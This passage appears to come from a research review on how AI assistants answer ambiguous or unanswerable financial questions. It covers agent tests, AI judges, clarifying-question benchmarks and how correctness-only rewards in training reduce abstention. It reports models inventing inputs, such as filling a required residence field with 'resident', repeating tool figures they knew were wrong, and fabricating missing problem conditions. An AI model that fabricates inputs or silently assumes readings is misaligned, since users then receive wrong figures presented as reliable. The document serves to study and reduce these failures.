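The third study used agents, which are models that can call tools over several steps. In one case, an Indian citizen living abroad sells units in a bond fund, bought for Rs. 500,000, at a gain of Rs. 52,835, and asks how much will reach their bank account. Because the investor lives abroad, the fund must withhold 30% of the gain plus a levy of 4% on that tax, a total of Rs. 16,484. The bank therefore receives Rs. 536,350 instead of the full Rs. 552,835. The question omits where the investor lives, but the agent can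 look it up in the investor's profile. The other case is the share-fund sale worked through earlier, where the tax depends on gains already taken that year.

Yadav and colleagues deliberately chose two models that had failed in earlier runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, so the results show how an agent can go wrong but not how often agents do.

Mentioning the decisive fact in a tool's description had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looked it up in 1 of 10 runs. When a tool or a checklist required the fact, the model looked it up in 10 of 10 runs and answered correctly every time. Requiring unrelated facts made the model open the same profile, but it then got the non-resident case right in at most 1 of 5 runs.

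Looking up a fact didn't guarantee that the model would use it. In another version of the non-resident case, the calculation tool had no input for residence and always returned the figure for somebody living in India. In all 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found out that the investor lived abroad, but in 14 of them it still repeated the tool's figure.

In all 10 runs with a checklist, GPT-4.1 looked up the facts but never gave the right answer. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% rate when asked, but it left out the tax unless the question asked for the amount after tax. In the other case, it applied a rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. Putting the current rule in the prompt raised its score on that case from 0 to 5 out of 5. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, GPT-4.1 reported the outdated result every time.

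The researchers also removed the investor's residence from the profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro then gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the information was missing. When a tool had a required field for residence, the model filled in "resident" itself, so the resulting number was based on a fabricated value. A developer who makes a field required should also check in code that its value came from the investor's records.

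Newer agents did much better. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each looked up the decisive facts without a reminder and answered correctly in all ten runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate for either model could be as high as 28%. The facts were available in these runs, so the result doesn't show what either model would do if the profile lacked one. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 99 of 126 answers wrong in the first study, so a model that gathers facts well may still misread an ambiguous field.

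### Why a check against the source misses these answers

A common safeguard is to check that every figure in a reply appears in the source. This can catch an invented number, but not GPT-4.1's Rs. 84,955 crore, because 84,955 was in the record. It would miss the wrong plan's return and the tool's figure for a resident for the same reason. In exploratory runs by Yadav and colleagues, a check that looked for each quoted percentage in the tool's output accepted 31 of 35 misleading answers to people who invested monthly.

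An AI judge can do better if it has a data dictionary, which is a short description of what each field measures. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol the 162 single-record answers from the first study and varied the other information it received. The answers included 61 acceptable ones and 96 wrong ones, of which 44 were mislabels and 52 were silent readings.

| Told the intended reading? | What the judge saw besides the answer | Mislabels named (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
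|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Adding the data without the dictionary made the judge accept more wrong answers (43 instead of 18), probably because the data showed that the figures were genuine. Adding the dictionary raised the number of mislabels the judge named from 17 to 40, but it also raised false alarms from 15 to 23, more than a third of the acceptable answers. A developer who used the judge to block replies automatically would lose many good ones.

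A judge in a live system doesn't know which reading the user intended, so the last two rows are closer to real use. The dictionary helped there too, and false alarms rose only from 15 to 17. But the judge accepted 42 of the 52 silent readings. It was instructed to decide whether each reply answered the question as asked, and a silent reading does answer a vague question.

Telling the judge the intended reading only partly solves the problem, even in an offline test, because a model that silently guessed that reading would still pass. A better rubric would list the possible readings and require the reply to name the one it used. Yadav and colleagues suggest writing a reference answer for each reading or requiring the model to state its interpretation, but they tested neither.

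The researchers wrote the dictionary used in these tests, and it was accurate. A company with outdated field descriptions should expect a smaller benefit. A weaker judge, gpt-oss-20b, also gained less. When given the intended reading and the data, it named 3 mislabels without the dictionary and 24 with it.

### Making the model compare the question with the data

A developer can try to prevent bad answers instead of catching them afterwards. Yadav and colleagues wrote a prompt that made the model state what the question asked for and what each field measured before answering. They tested it with gpt-oss-20b on the single-record questions from the first study.

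| Out of 53 answers | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 | 9 |
| Plainly correct | 11 | 0 |
| Asked the user a question | 1 | 33 |
| Appropriate behaviour | 12 | 29 |

The check prevented most of the wrong answers, but mainly by making the model ask the user. Many of those questions were reasonable, since the record often lacked the right figure. However, a model that always asked would have behaved appropriately in 41 of the 53 cases, compared with 29 for the model with the check. The check also eliminated all 11 of the model's plainly correct answers. When the data was fully labelled and the model had no reason to ask, it still asked in 21 of 53 cases, and the number of wrong answers stayed about the same (8 without the check and 9 with it).

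Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much an unnecessary question costs compared with a wrong answer. Call that ratio *c*. The published totals for 107 answers, about half of them with labelled data, imply these approximate costs:

- Doing nothing costs 47, from 47 wrong answers.
- Using the check costs 20 + 26*c*, from 20 wrong answers and 26 unnecessary questions.
- Always asking costs 66*c*, from 66 unnecessary questions.

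The check does the least harm only if *c* lies between about 0.5 and 1. If a wrong figure is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary question, which is plausible in finance, always asking does less harm, partly because half the test used misleading records. In a system whose data usually match the question, always asking would annoy nearly every user, and the check would annoy many. The prompt needs a rule that lets the model answer when the data match, and no published test includes one yet.

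### Tested and untested safeguards

From the three studies, Yadav and colleagues derive eight controls for financial assistants. They have some evidence for the first four:

| Control | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Require each decisive fact from the investor's records | Both failing agents then looked it up, but only one answered correctly |
| Supply the current rule and calculate tax in code | The rule fixed one model on one case (0 to 5 out of 5) |
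| Describe each data field and check it against the question | Accurate names helped with some mislabels; the prompt check asked too often |
| Give the judge a data dictionary and a reference answer for each reading | The dictionary worked for mislabels; nobody has tested the reference answers |
| Label every figure with its reading | Proposed only |
| Put the figure for the user's own holding first | Proposed only |
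| Keep account services separate from investment advice | Proposed only |
| Record the reading, facts and rule behind each answer | Proposed only |

The evidence comes from one country and one type of product. Models may have better information about the rules of larger markets, in which case they would use outdated rules less often there. The studies also used questions written for the purpose, not collected from users, so the results don't show how often assistants make these mistakes in practice.

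All four researchers work for TIFIN. TIFIN (2026) describes itself as a platform of companies that apply AI to financial services, and Outlook Business' *US Fintech Platform TIFIN Debuts in Indian Market* covers the launch of TIFIN's paid assistant for Indian mutual fund investors. A company that sells such assistants could benefit from research showing that they need extra controls. But the paper also reports that its own prompt check asked too often and that the newest agents didn't need reminders to look up facts. Outsiders can also recompute the fund returns from public prices.

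Labelling every figure is probably the most useful untested control, because it directly addresses the unstated readings that the judge accepted. It would also be easy to test. A developer could rerun the open questions about plans and payment patterns with an instruction to state the plan and payment pattern beside every return, then count how many unstated readings remain.

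## Asking the user and using the reply

When a question has more than one reading, a system can ask the user which one they mean, give a labelled answer for each, or answer under the most likely reading and state that assumption. The best choice depends on how likely each reading is, how much harm a wrong answer does, and how much trouble each kind of reply causes the user.

### What a question costs

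Suppose a user asks for a company's operating margin, and there is a 0.7 probability that they mean the whole company and a 0.3 probability that they mean its largest segment. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a clarifying question has a loss of *c*, which covers the user's time and the delay. Answering for the whole company then has an expected loss of 0.3. If the reply makes clear which margin the user means and the system then answers correctly, asking has a loss of only *c*, so it is better than guessing when *c* is below 0.3.

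*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a system should ask a question only if the improvement it can expect from knowing the reply exceeds the burden of asking. Here the reply would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.7 to 1, so the expected improvement is 0.3. If a wrong margin would do ten times as much harm, perhaps because it goes into a loan application, the expected improvement is 3. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% confident" would treat the two cases alike. The paper's tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, but not company accounts. The value-based rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

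The reply may be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies agents that remember their users' preferences, derives a stricter condition that an agent should ask only if the chance of error without asking exceeds the cost of the question, *c*, plus the chance that the reply is wrong. If users misunderstand the question one time in ten, *c* has to be below 0.2 instead of 0.3. The same subtraction should apply when the system misuses a correct reply.

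The other two options can be even less of a burden on the user. If the answer gives both margins with labels, the user only has to read a second figure. If it states an assumption and the assumption is right, the user has nothing more to do. If the assumption is wrong, the user either notices and corrects it or overlooks the label and leaves with the wrong figure. This table uses invented values: a burden of 0.10 for answering a question or making a correction, a burden of 0.02 for reading a second figure, and a 20% chance of overlooking the label.

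| Reply | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The company's margin, with no label | 0.30 |
| A clarifying question | 0.10 |
| The company's margin, with the assumption stated | 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.08 |
| Both margins, labelled | 0.02 |

Labelled alternatives work best here, though their advantage shrinks as the number of readings grows. The choice between stating an assumption and asking is closer, and asking would be better if users overlooked more than about 26% of the labels.

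People make roughly the same trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When participants didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the menu was short and to ask for clarification if the menu was long. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to ask when a mistake would have more serious consequences. The experiments do not show which reply serves the listener best.

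In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a method that estimates the value of asking a question and the value of answering immediately, then picks the option with the higher value. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, the method often estimated that asking first added no value. With one small model, it was the only method tested whose total number of questions and corrections fell once corrections were possible. Extra reasoning didn't have this effect. Without the method, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings.

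The simulated users knew what they meant and corrected answers that didn't match it. A real user who receives "15.0%" with no label may not be able to tell that it is the wrong margin. The result therefore supports answering under an assumption only if the answer states that assumption.

### PACIFIC and the missing detail

*PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022) is an early financial dataset in which a system sometimes has to ask a clarifying question. It builds on TAT-QA, which has about six self-contained questions for each page. Annotators arranged each page's questions into a conversation and shortened the follow-ups, for example to "How about that for EMEA?" They also made some questions ambiguous by deleting one detail. A second annotator then wrote a clarifying question about that detail, and the detail became the user's reply.

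For example, one TAT-QA question asks for the write-offs of lease and loan receivables in December 2019. The *PACIFIC* version omits the kinds of receivable, and the stored response is a question about which portfolio segment the user means. The user replies that they want both kinds, and the answer is $16 million and $47 million. A system that gave both figures with labels would have satisfied this user a turn earlier, but it would have scored almost nothing because the stored response is a question.

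The task has three parts:

1. Decide whether the user's question needs clarification.
2. If it does, write the clarifying question.
3. If it doesn't, answer from the table and text.

The dataset contains 2,757 conversations with 19,008 turns, of which 2,462 (13.0%) require a clarifying question. The best system of 2022 matched the stored response exactly on 61.9% of test turns, compared with 86.3% for human experts. A version built on a different base model had an F1 score of 91.1 out of 100 for deciding whether to ask, and its clarifying question matched the stored one 71.1% of the time.

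Selecting evidence caused more errors than deciding when to ask. In a sample of 100 errors, 46 came from picking the wrong evidence or missing some of it. In 11 the system answered an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, in 7 it asked needlessly, and in another 7 it asked the wrong thing. Real users' questions may be harder to interpret than this dataset suggests, because every ambiguous question in it lacks exactly one detail.

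The models are long out of date, but a more lasting fault is that the official score doesn't measure whether the system reaches the right answer after asking, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Clarify*. They added a simulated user who replies to the clarifying question, then scored the answer that followed. The last column below gives that score as an F1 from 0 to 100 for overlap with the stored answer, counting only conversations where the model had asked.

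| Model | Chose correctly between asking and answering | Score after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5, ten examples | 91.9% | 49.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, ten examples and a "proactive" prompt | 91.8% | 29.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1% | 56.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, trained on simulated conversations | 94.8% | 62.0 |

The scores in the first column overstate how well every model decides when to ask. Only 16% of the turns in this part of the dataset need a question, so a system that never asked would choose correctly 83.9% of the time. Gemini Ultra, another model in the test, scored 84.5%. The second column shows that two prompts can lead to equally good decisions about when to ask but very different answers afterwards. Each model asked in a different set of conversations, so small differences in that column mean little.

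The training method in the last row compares asking with answering at each turn. If the model makes the wrong choice, training makes that response less likely. If it rightly asks, a simulated user replies and the conversation continues until the model answers. Training then favours the whole exchange only if the answer is good enough. In a run with 50 conversations, removing the simulated continuation lowered the score after the reply from 57.2 to 50.1. It barely changed how well the model recognised ambiguous questions, so using a reply is evidently a separate skill from knowing when to ask.

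### FinInteract and the yes-or-no user

FinInteract, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, focuses on that skill. Each of its 173 items (53 in English and 120 in Chinese) has one answer for the "default" reading of the question and another for the "intended" reading. A hidden note identifies the intended reading without giving the number. In the item on Meta's operating income, the note specifies the consolidated company in 2023, so the right answer is $46.75 billion, not the segment's $62.87 billion.

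The system can search for a passage, which contains both figures, or ask a simulated user a question. GPT-5 plays the user and has access to the hidden note, but may reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". If the system asks whether the user means the company as a whole, the reply is "yes" and the system should answer $46.75 billion. The system has up to ten rounds of searching, asking and answering.

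These are the percentages of items answered correctly under the intended reading:

| Model | From memory | Search only | Search, and may ask | Must ask four times | Told the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.2 | 28.3 | 11.6 | – | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.6 | 35.8 | 28.9 | – | 91.9 |

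In the last column, the model gets the hidden note and a passage with both figures. The high scores show that the models could read the accounts well enough. Yadav and colleagues, who call FinInteract the closest work to their own, describe its finding as a failure of interaction rather than financial knowledge. Both the note and the passage mattered, since the two Qwen models scored about 0% when they received the note but no passage.

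Being able to ask the user helped GPT-5 but hurt GPT-4o and both Qwen models. Wang and colleagues also tested seven newer models on 50 items each, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash improved, with its score rising from 6% to 30%. The other six gained nothing. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 46% to 44%, and GPT-5.6 from 36% to 30%. A six-point change on 50 items is only three answers, so the smaller drops may be due to chance.

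Most models asked about a relevant ambiguity. GPT-5 raised at least one category of ambiguity that applied to the item in 86% of its questions, and GPT-4o did so in 94%. The most common failure by far was asking about the right category and then answering wrongly, at 67% for GPT-5 and 89% for GPT-4o.

In 87% of GPT-4o's errors in this mode, it declined to give a figure after the user had replied, often asking for yet more detail. GPT-5-mini kept asking open questions, such as which fiscal year the user meant, that the simulated user couldn't answer with a yes or no. GPT-5-mini still got none of 50 items right when the researchers let the user reply freely.

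However, the figures for asking about the right category are based on lenient scoring. A question counts if it mentions the category at all, and many of the models' questions covered several things at once. Only 6% of GPT-5's first questions were mainly about the right category. A yes/no question that covers several things settles them all only if the user says "yes". If the user answers "no" to "Do you mean consolidated GAAP operating income for fiscal 2023?", the system still doesn't know whether the entity, the measure or the year was wrong.

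Even a well-chosen yes-or-no question may not identify the reading the user intends. The question about Meta has three plausible scopes, the company and two segments, so if the user says "no" to the company, two remain. Among *n* equally likely readings, one yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/*n* to at most 2/*n*. With twelve readings, that is a gain of about eight percentage points, and identifying the right one can take four such questions. Asking "Which of these figures do you want?" would often identify it in one turn, but the benchmark's user can't answer that question.

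### What the low scores measure

Wang and colleagues use the paired answers to show how a dataset with one gold answer can mislead. With search only, GPT-4o scored 37.0% when they graded its outputs against the default reading and 12.1% when they graded the same outputs against the intended one. They conclude that the model's score on an ordinary benchmark would have been 3.1 times its true competence.

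That conclusion assumes that every user means the intended reading. If 70% of users meant the default, as in the earlier example, GPT-4o would have satisfied 29.5% of all users (0.7 × 37.0 + 0.3 × 12.1). The re-grading shows that changing the gold answer can triple the same model's score, but it can't show which score is the true one, because the questions did not come from users. Some of the default readings, including Meta's, are also debatable.

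The construction also keeps unaided scores low. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini made ten attempts in total at each candidate question without the hidden note, and the researchers rejected the question if two or more attempts reached the intended answer and reading. This helps explain why the OpenAI models in the table scored 0.6% from memory, while models from six other companies averaged 10.0%. But in the measured construction run, the filter rejected only about 1.5% of the questions that reached it. The pairing itself probably lowers scores more than the filter does, since the simulated user always means something other than the reading labelled as the natural one.

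Two finance-literate annotators also tried 50 items, with a passage showing both figures and the chance to ask one yes-or-no question per item. They chose the intended answer 30.0% of the time, while choosing at random between the two figures would have given about 50%. On the Chinese items, they still chose the default 72.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to get the right information from one question. It may also mean that a finance professional would rarely have the intended reading of some items in mind.

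The scoring treats a refusal and a wrong number alike, which makes asking look worse for GPT-4o than it was. Allowing the model to ask cut its correct answers from 12.1% to 4.6%, but also cut the share of replies that gave the default figure from 37.0% to 6.4%. A user who would rather get no figure than the wrong one might prefer the version that can ask. FinInteract also lists a mode in which the model gives every reading with its answer, but Wang and colleagues report no result for it. A developer choosing between asking and giving labelled alternatives would need that result most.

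Every item in the benchmark is ambiguous, so a system that asks about everything is not penalised for needless questions. *PACIFIC* can test for needless asking because most of its questions are clear, but its official scoring stops once the system has asked. A better test would mix clear and ambiguous questions, let the user reply in words, and mark the final answer. It would also need more questions about periods and filing versions, which FinInteract barely covers.

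### Telling the model what might be ambiguous

FinInteract's five categories can also guide the model. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each category as resolved or unknown, ask about the unknown ones one at a time, and answer only when nothing necessary remained unknown. On 50 items, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 46.0%. Telling the model to always ask, without guidance on what to ask about, lowered accuracy to 10.0%.

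The gain is six items, and the researchers ran no significance test. They also didn't test the steps separately, so the improvement may have come from the rule about when to answer rather than from better questions. That seems quite possible, given how often models asked good questions and then failed to commit to an answer.

Fine-tuning produced a clearer change in what a model asked. The researchers privately told a larger model the right category, used it to generate example conversations, and trained the small Qwen3-4B on them. On 51 held-out items, the trained model asked a question every time, up from 55% of items, and asked about the right category on 69%, up from 25%. Further reinforcement learning made little difference. Accuracy in this run is uninformative because the search tool returned the evidence for the intended reading.

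A separate test removed that leak and trained one version of the model on each of the two largest categories. Each test had 40 items, and the results went in opposite directions:

| Correct answers | Choice of measure | Choice of entity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| After training, always asks | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| Asks only where the untrained model would have asked | 35.0% | 30.0% |

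Asking the user which measure they meant, such as GAAP or adjusted income, helped because the untrained model usually couldn't pick the intended one. Asking which entity they meant made results worse, because the untrained model had often answered correctly without asking, and the needless question turned some of those answers into wrong ones. The prompt check in the fund study also asked needlessly, even when the data were fully labelled.

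The last row comes from a fix that needs no further training. If the untrained model would ask a question, the system uses the trained model's conversation. Otherwise, it uses the untrained model's direct answer. The untrained model asked on 40% of the entity items and 50% of the measure items, so this avoids just over half of the conversations that include questions.

Whether the fix is worthwhile again depends on *c*, here the burden of all the questions in one conversation, measured in correct answers. Across the two categories together, always asking gives 41.3% correct answers and the selective version gives 32.5%. Per item, the selective version gives about 0.09 fewer correct answers and has 0.55 fewer conversations with questions. It is better only if *c* is above about 0.16, so a user who minds a wrong figure much more than a few questions is better off with the model that always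 asks.

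## What a reward for the right number teaches

Under a numeric-answer reward, clarifying questions and abstentions get the same reward as a wrong number because they never match the gold answer. The effect on the model depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates. For GRPO, which Fin-R1 and several other financial models use, this calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### Eight answers to one question

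Once a checker has given a reward to each answer in a group, GRPO calculates that answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

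Here are three questions about the invented company from earlier, each with eight answers. An answer earns 1 if it matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Answers | Group mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth (answerable, gold answer 12.5%) | 3 right | 0.375 | +1.29 |
| | 4 wrong | | −0.77 |
| | 1 abstention | | −0.77 |
| Interest cover (unanswerable, nothing can match) | 7 fabricated numbers | 0 | 0 |
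| | 1 abstention | | 0 |
| Operating margin (underspecified, gold answer 15.0%) | 5 give 15.0% | 0.625 | +0.77 |
| | 2 give 20.0% | | −1.29 |
| | 1 clarifying question | | −1.29 |

On the interest cover question, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question about either fabricating or abstaining.

Any pressure to fabricate must therefore come from other questions. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so on the revenue question, where the abstention gets −0.77, the seven numerical answers total +0.77, even though four of them are wrong. The update favours giving a number over abstaining, which is correct for this question because it has an answer. But the habit may carry over to questions like interest cover, where the reward does nothing to correct it. We can't calculate how much carries over, so that needs an experiment.

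An unanswerable question can also have a gold number that a model might guess. The original debt question had a gold answer of 9.562, although the table had no figure for 2006. If one of eight answers were 9.562, it would get an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven, including "the schedule starts in 2007", would each get −0.38. The rarer the match, the larger its advantage, so a lucky guess at an arbitrary number is reinforced more strongly than any right answer in the table.

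On the margin question, asking scores as badly as choosing the other reading. The penalty also grows as the model learns the annotator's preference. Once seven answers in eight match the gold reading, a single clarifying question gets −2.65. This does little harm if nearly every user would mean the gold reading, but it also discourages asking when the annotator's choice was arbitrary.

If the checker looks only at the number, "15.0% for the company as a whole" gets the same reward as "15.0%", so stating the assumption neither raises nor lowers the model's reward.

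### What earned a reward in Fin-R1 and FinWorld

Liu and colleagues trained Fin-R1 in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 60,091 worked answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and filtered for quality. Almost half of the questions came from FinCorpus, a collection of Chinese financial material. FinQA and ConvFinQA supplied 10,577, and much of the rest came from a general set of financial instructions, professional exams and news classification.

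The second stage used GRPO on questions with a stored solution. An answer earned one point for following the required format, with the reasoning and the final answer each between set markers, and another if a judge model found that it agreed with the gold answer. A correctly formatted abstention or wrong number therefore earned one point, and a correctly formatted right answer earned two. When all eight answers follow the format, the extra point doesn't change their advantages, so the figures in the table apply to Fin-R1. Neither reward gives credit for abstaining, asking or naming a missing input.

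The prompt for checking answers gives the language model judge only the gold answer and the model's answer. Liu and colleagues left out the question because adding it raised the error rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 0.4% to 8.0% when they tested judges on 100 FinQA questions. But without the question, a judge can't detect a second reading or a missing input, so it has no basis for recognising a sensible alternative to the gold answer.

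The GRPO stage also brought back questions that the first stage had excluded because the generated answer disagreed with the gold one. Liu and colleagues describe these as hard questions, and many probably are. But a strong model would also be likely to disagree with the gold answer if that answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. The GRPO data may therefore contain a higher share of ill-posed questions than the original datasets.

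GRPO can also reward something other than a stored answer. *FinWorld* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform that trains language models with GRPO in two stages. The first uses financial reasoning datasets. The platform's collection has more than 80,000 samples in Chinese and English, and its sources include FinQA and material for accountancy and investment exams. In the second stage, the model chooses whether to buy, hold or sell in a real or simulated market, and the reward depends on its returns.

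In the market stage, a bad trade loses money, while holding costs nothing if the model has no open position. Doing nothing can therefore score better than a bad guess, which isn't possible under Fin-R1's accuracy reward. But learning when not to trade is very different from learning to recognise that a filing doesn't report interest expense.

### Refusals before and after training

The best direct evidence on whether the habit carries over comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 answerable competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

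The researchers used PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, rather than with a group average as GRPO does. Abstaining on an answerable problem still earns less than the expected reward, so PPO also discourages it, but the exact figures in the GRPO table don't apply.

They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 school-level word problems, 246 competition problems that people had checked, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

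Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Song and colleagues report a substantial drop for all four models on all three sets. After training, eleven of the twelve refusal rates were below 10%, and the twelfth was 16%.

One of their examples shows what the trained models did instead. Somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number given that the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem the numbers begin with 1, so there were 69 of them and the missing one is 7. Without that condition, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 missing. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers, did the algebra correctly and answered 37. This is much like assuming a figure for interest expense and then calculating interest cover correctly.

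The experiment shows that a reward for right answers can make a model abstain less, even if no unanswerable question appears in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to decline 70% of the unanswerable word problems before this training and 92% after it. Because the rate was already high, the experiment doesn't show that the reward created the problem.

The true fabrication rates may be somewhat lower than these figures. Song and colleagues counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know," so a model that wrote "not enough information" in the answer box would have counted as failing to refuse.

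### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. On these, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. On answerable problems, abstaining still earned 0.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the new versions, usually by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one example from its instructions, Suzanne runs a 5-kilometre race, and her parents give $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each one after that, for a total of $310. The unanswerable version says only that she runs "a race". The model could also introduce an impossible condition, ask about somebody who isn't in the problem, or cut the question off. It could decline to rewrite a problem if none of these changes suited it.

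In this table, the first number in each cell is for standard training and the second for training with the 10% mix.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions declined (%)** | | | | |
| Word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| Competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| Factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
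| **Answerable problems solved (%)** | | | | |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 | 70 → 70 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 11 → 9 | 23 → 22 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 19 | 17 → 17 |
| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

The three larger models learned to decline most unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up declining 85% of unanswerable word problems, up from 30% at the start, so the mix did much more than undo the damage. The two instruction-tuned models often reached that point within 50 of the 200 training steps.

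The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics, probably because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Each training step used 1,024 problems, so with a 10% mix about 102 were unanswerable. A model that abstains on 1% of those would produce about one abstention per step to reward. The smallest model also had a shorter answer limit, 3,000 tokens rather than 8,000, which may have made it harder to work out that a problem had no solution.

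Adding more unanswerable problems fixed this. When they made up 30% of the mix, the small model's average refusal rate rose to about 90%, and its accuracy on answerable problems barely changed. The right share seems to depend on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 1% share had almost no effect, 10% brought the average refusal rate to about 80%, and 50% brought it to about 95% but cut accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

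At 10%, most accuracy losses were between one and five points. The larger losses were all on the AMC test, which has only 40 problems, so a ten-point loss is four problems. The small model lost that much even though it almost never declined the unanswerable mathematics problems, so needless abstention is unlikely to explain its loss.

Whether the trade is worthwhile again depends on how common unanswerable questions are. On school word problems, the mix lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by two points and raised its refusals by 80 points, so it increases the total number of appropriate responses if more than about 2.4% of questions are unanswerable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost five points and gained 77, the threshold is about 6.1%. At least 6.3% of the questions sent to the Korean financial chatbot described earlier were unanswerable, so with those questions both models would give more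 appropriate responses in total, though the second would only just pass its threshold.

Song and colleagues don't report false abstention rates. A fall in accuracy shows that the model solved fewer problems, but not whether it declined the others or got them wrong. The omission matters most for the factual questions. Because the training contained only mathematics, Song and colleagues regard the refusal rates of 94% and 99% as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That may be right, but the factual test had no answerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

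Some of the training data was also faulty. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples from o3-mini and GPT-4o and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewritten problems to be properly unanswerable. At that rate, about 520 of the roughly 4,000 unanswerable problems in the 10% mix were faulty. If a faulty problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for declining it and not for solving it, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. The two reviewers reached only moderate agreement (kappa 0.52) even after discussing their disagreements, which suggests that some of the problems were hard to classify even for people with the right expertise.

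Anyone preparing a similar mix from company accounts should be able to do better, because the problems are easier to check. An accountant can usually tell whether a table gives interest expense much faster than a mathematician can tell whether an Olympiad problem still has a unique solution. The check still matters because, at GPT-4o's rate of 66.78%, a third of its unanswerable problems would have taught a model trained on them the wrong lesson or one too obvious to be useful.

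### Reasoning training without a reward

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar decline across a much wider range of questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, when they should have abstained, than the ordinary models they were made from. The decline also appeared on mathematics and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training. Some of these tests deleted everything before the final question, yet the models often invented the missing context and solved the resulting problem.

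The 24% is limited evidence about rewards because both models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, not from a reward for right answers. The models were s1.1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B, and a distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek-R1, which produced the distilled model's examples, was trained with reinforcement learning and may have passed on the effects of that training, but the comparison can't separate them from the effect of imitating long solutions in general.

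The same study also tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints, which come closer to a before-and-after comparison of a reward. Tülu's developers released the model after each stage of training: imitation, then human preferences, then PPO with verifiable rewards on mathematics and precise instructions. Abstention fell after the last stage, as it did in the experiment by Song and colleagues. But on questions with a missing detail, it had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples at that stage contained few such questions. Changing only the reward may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

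Part of the effect also appears without further training. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems. Its abstention rate didn't improve on one set of problems with missing information and fell on another. A similar test with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

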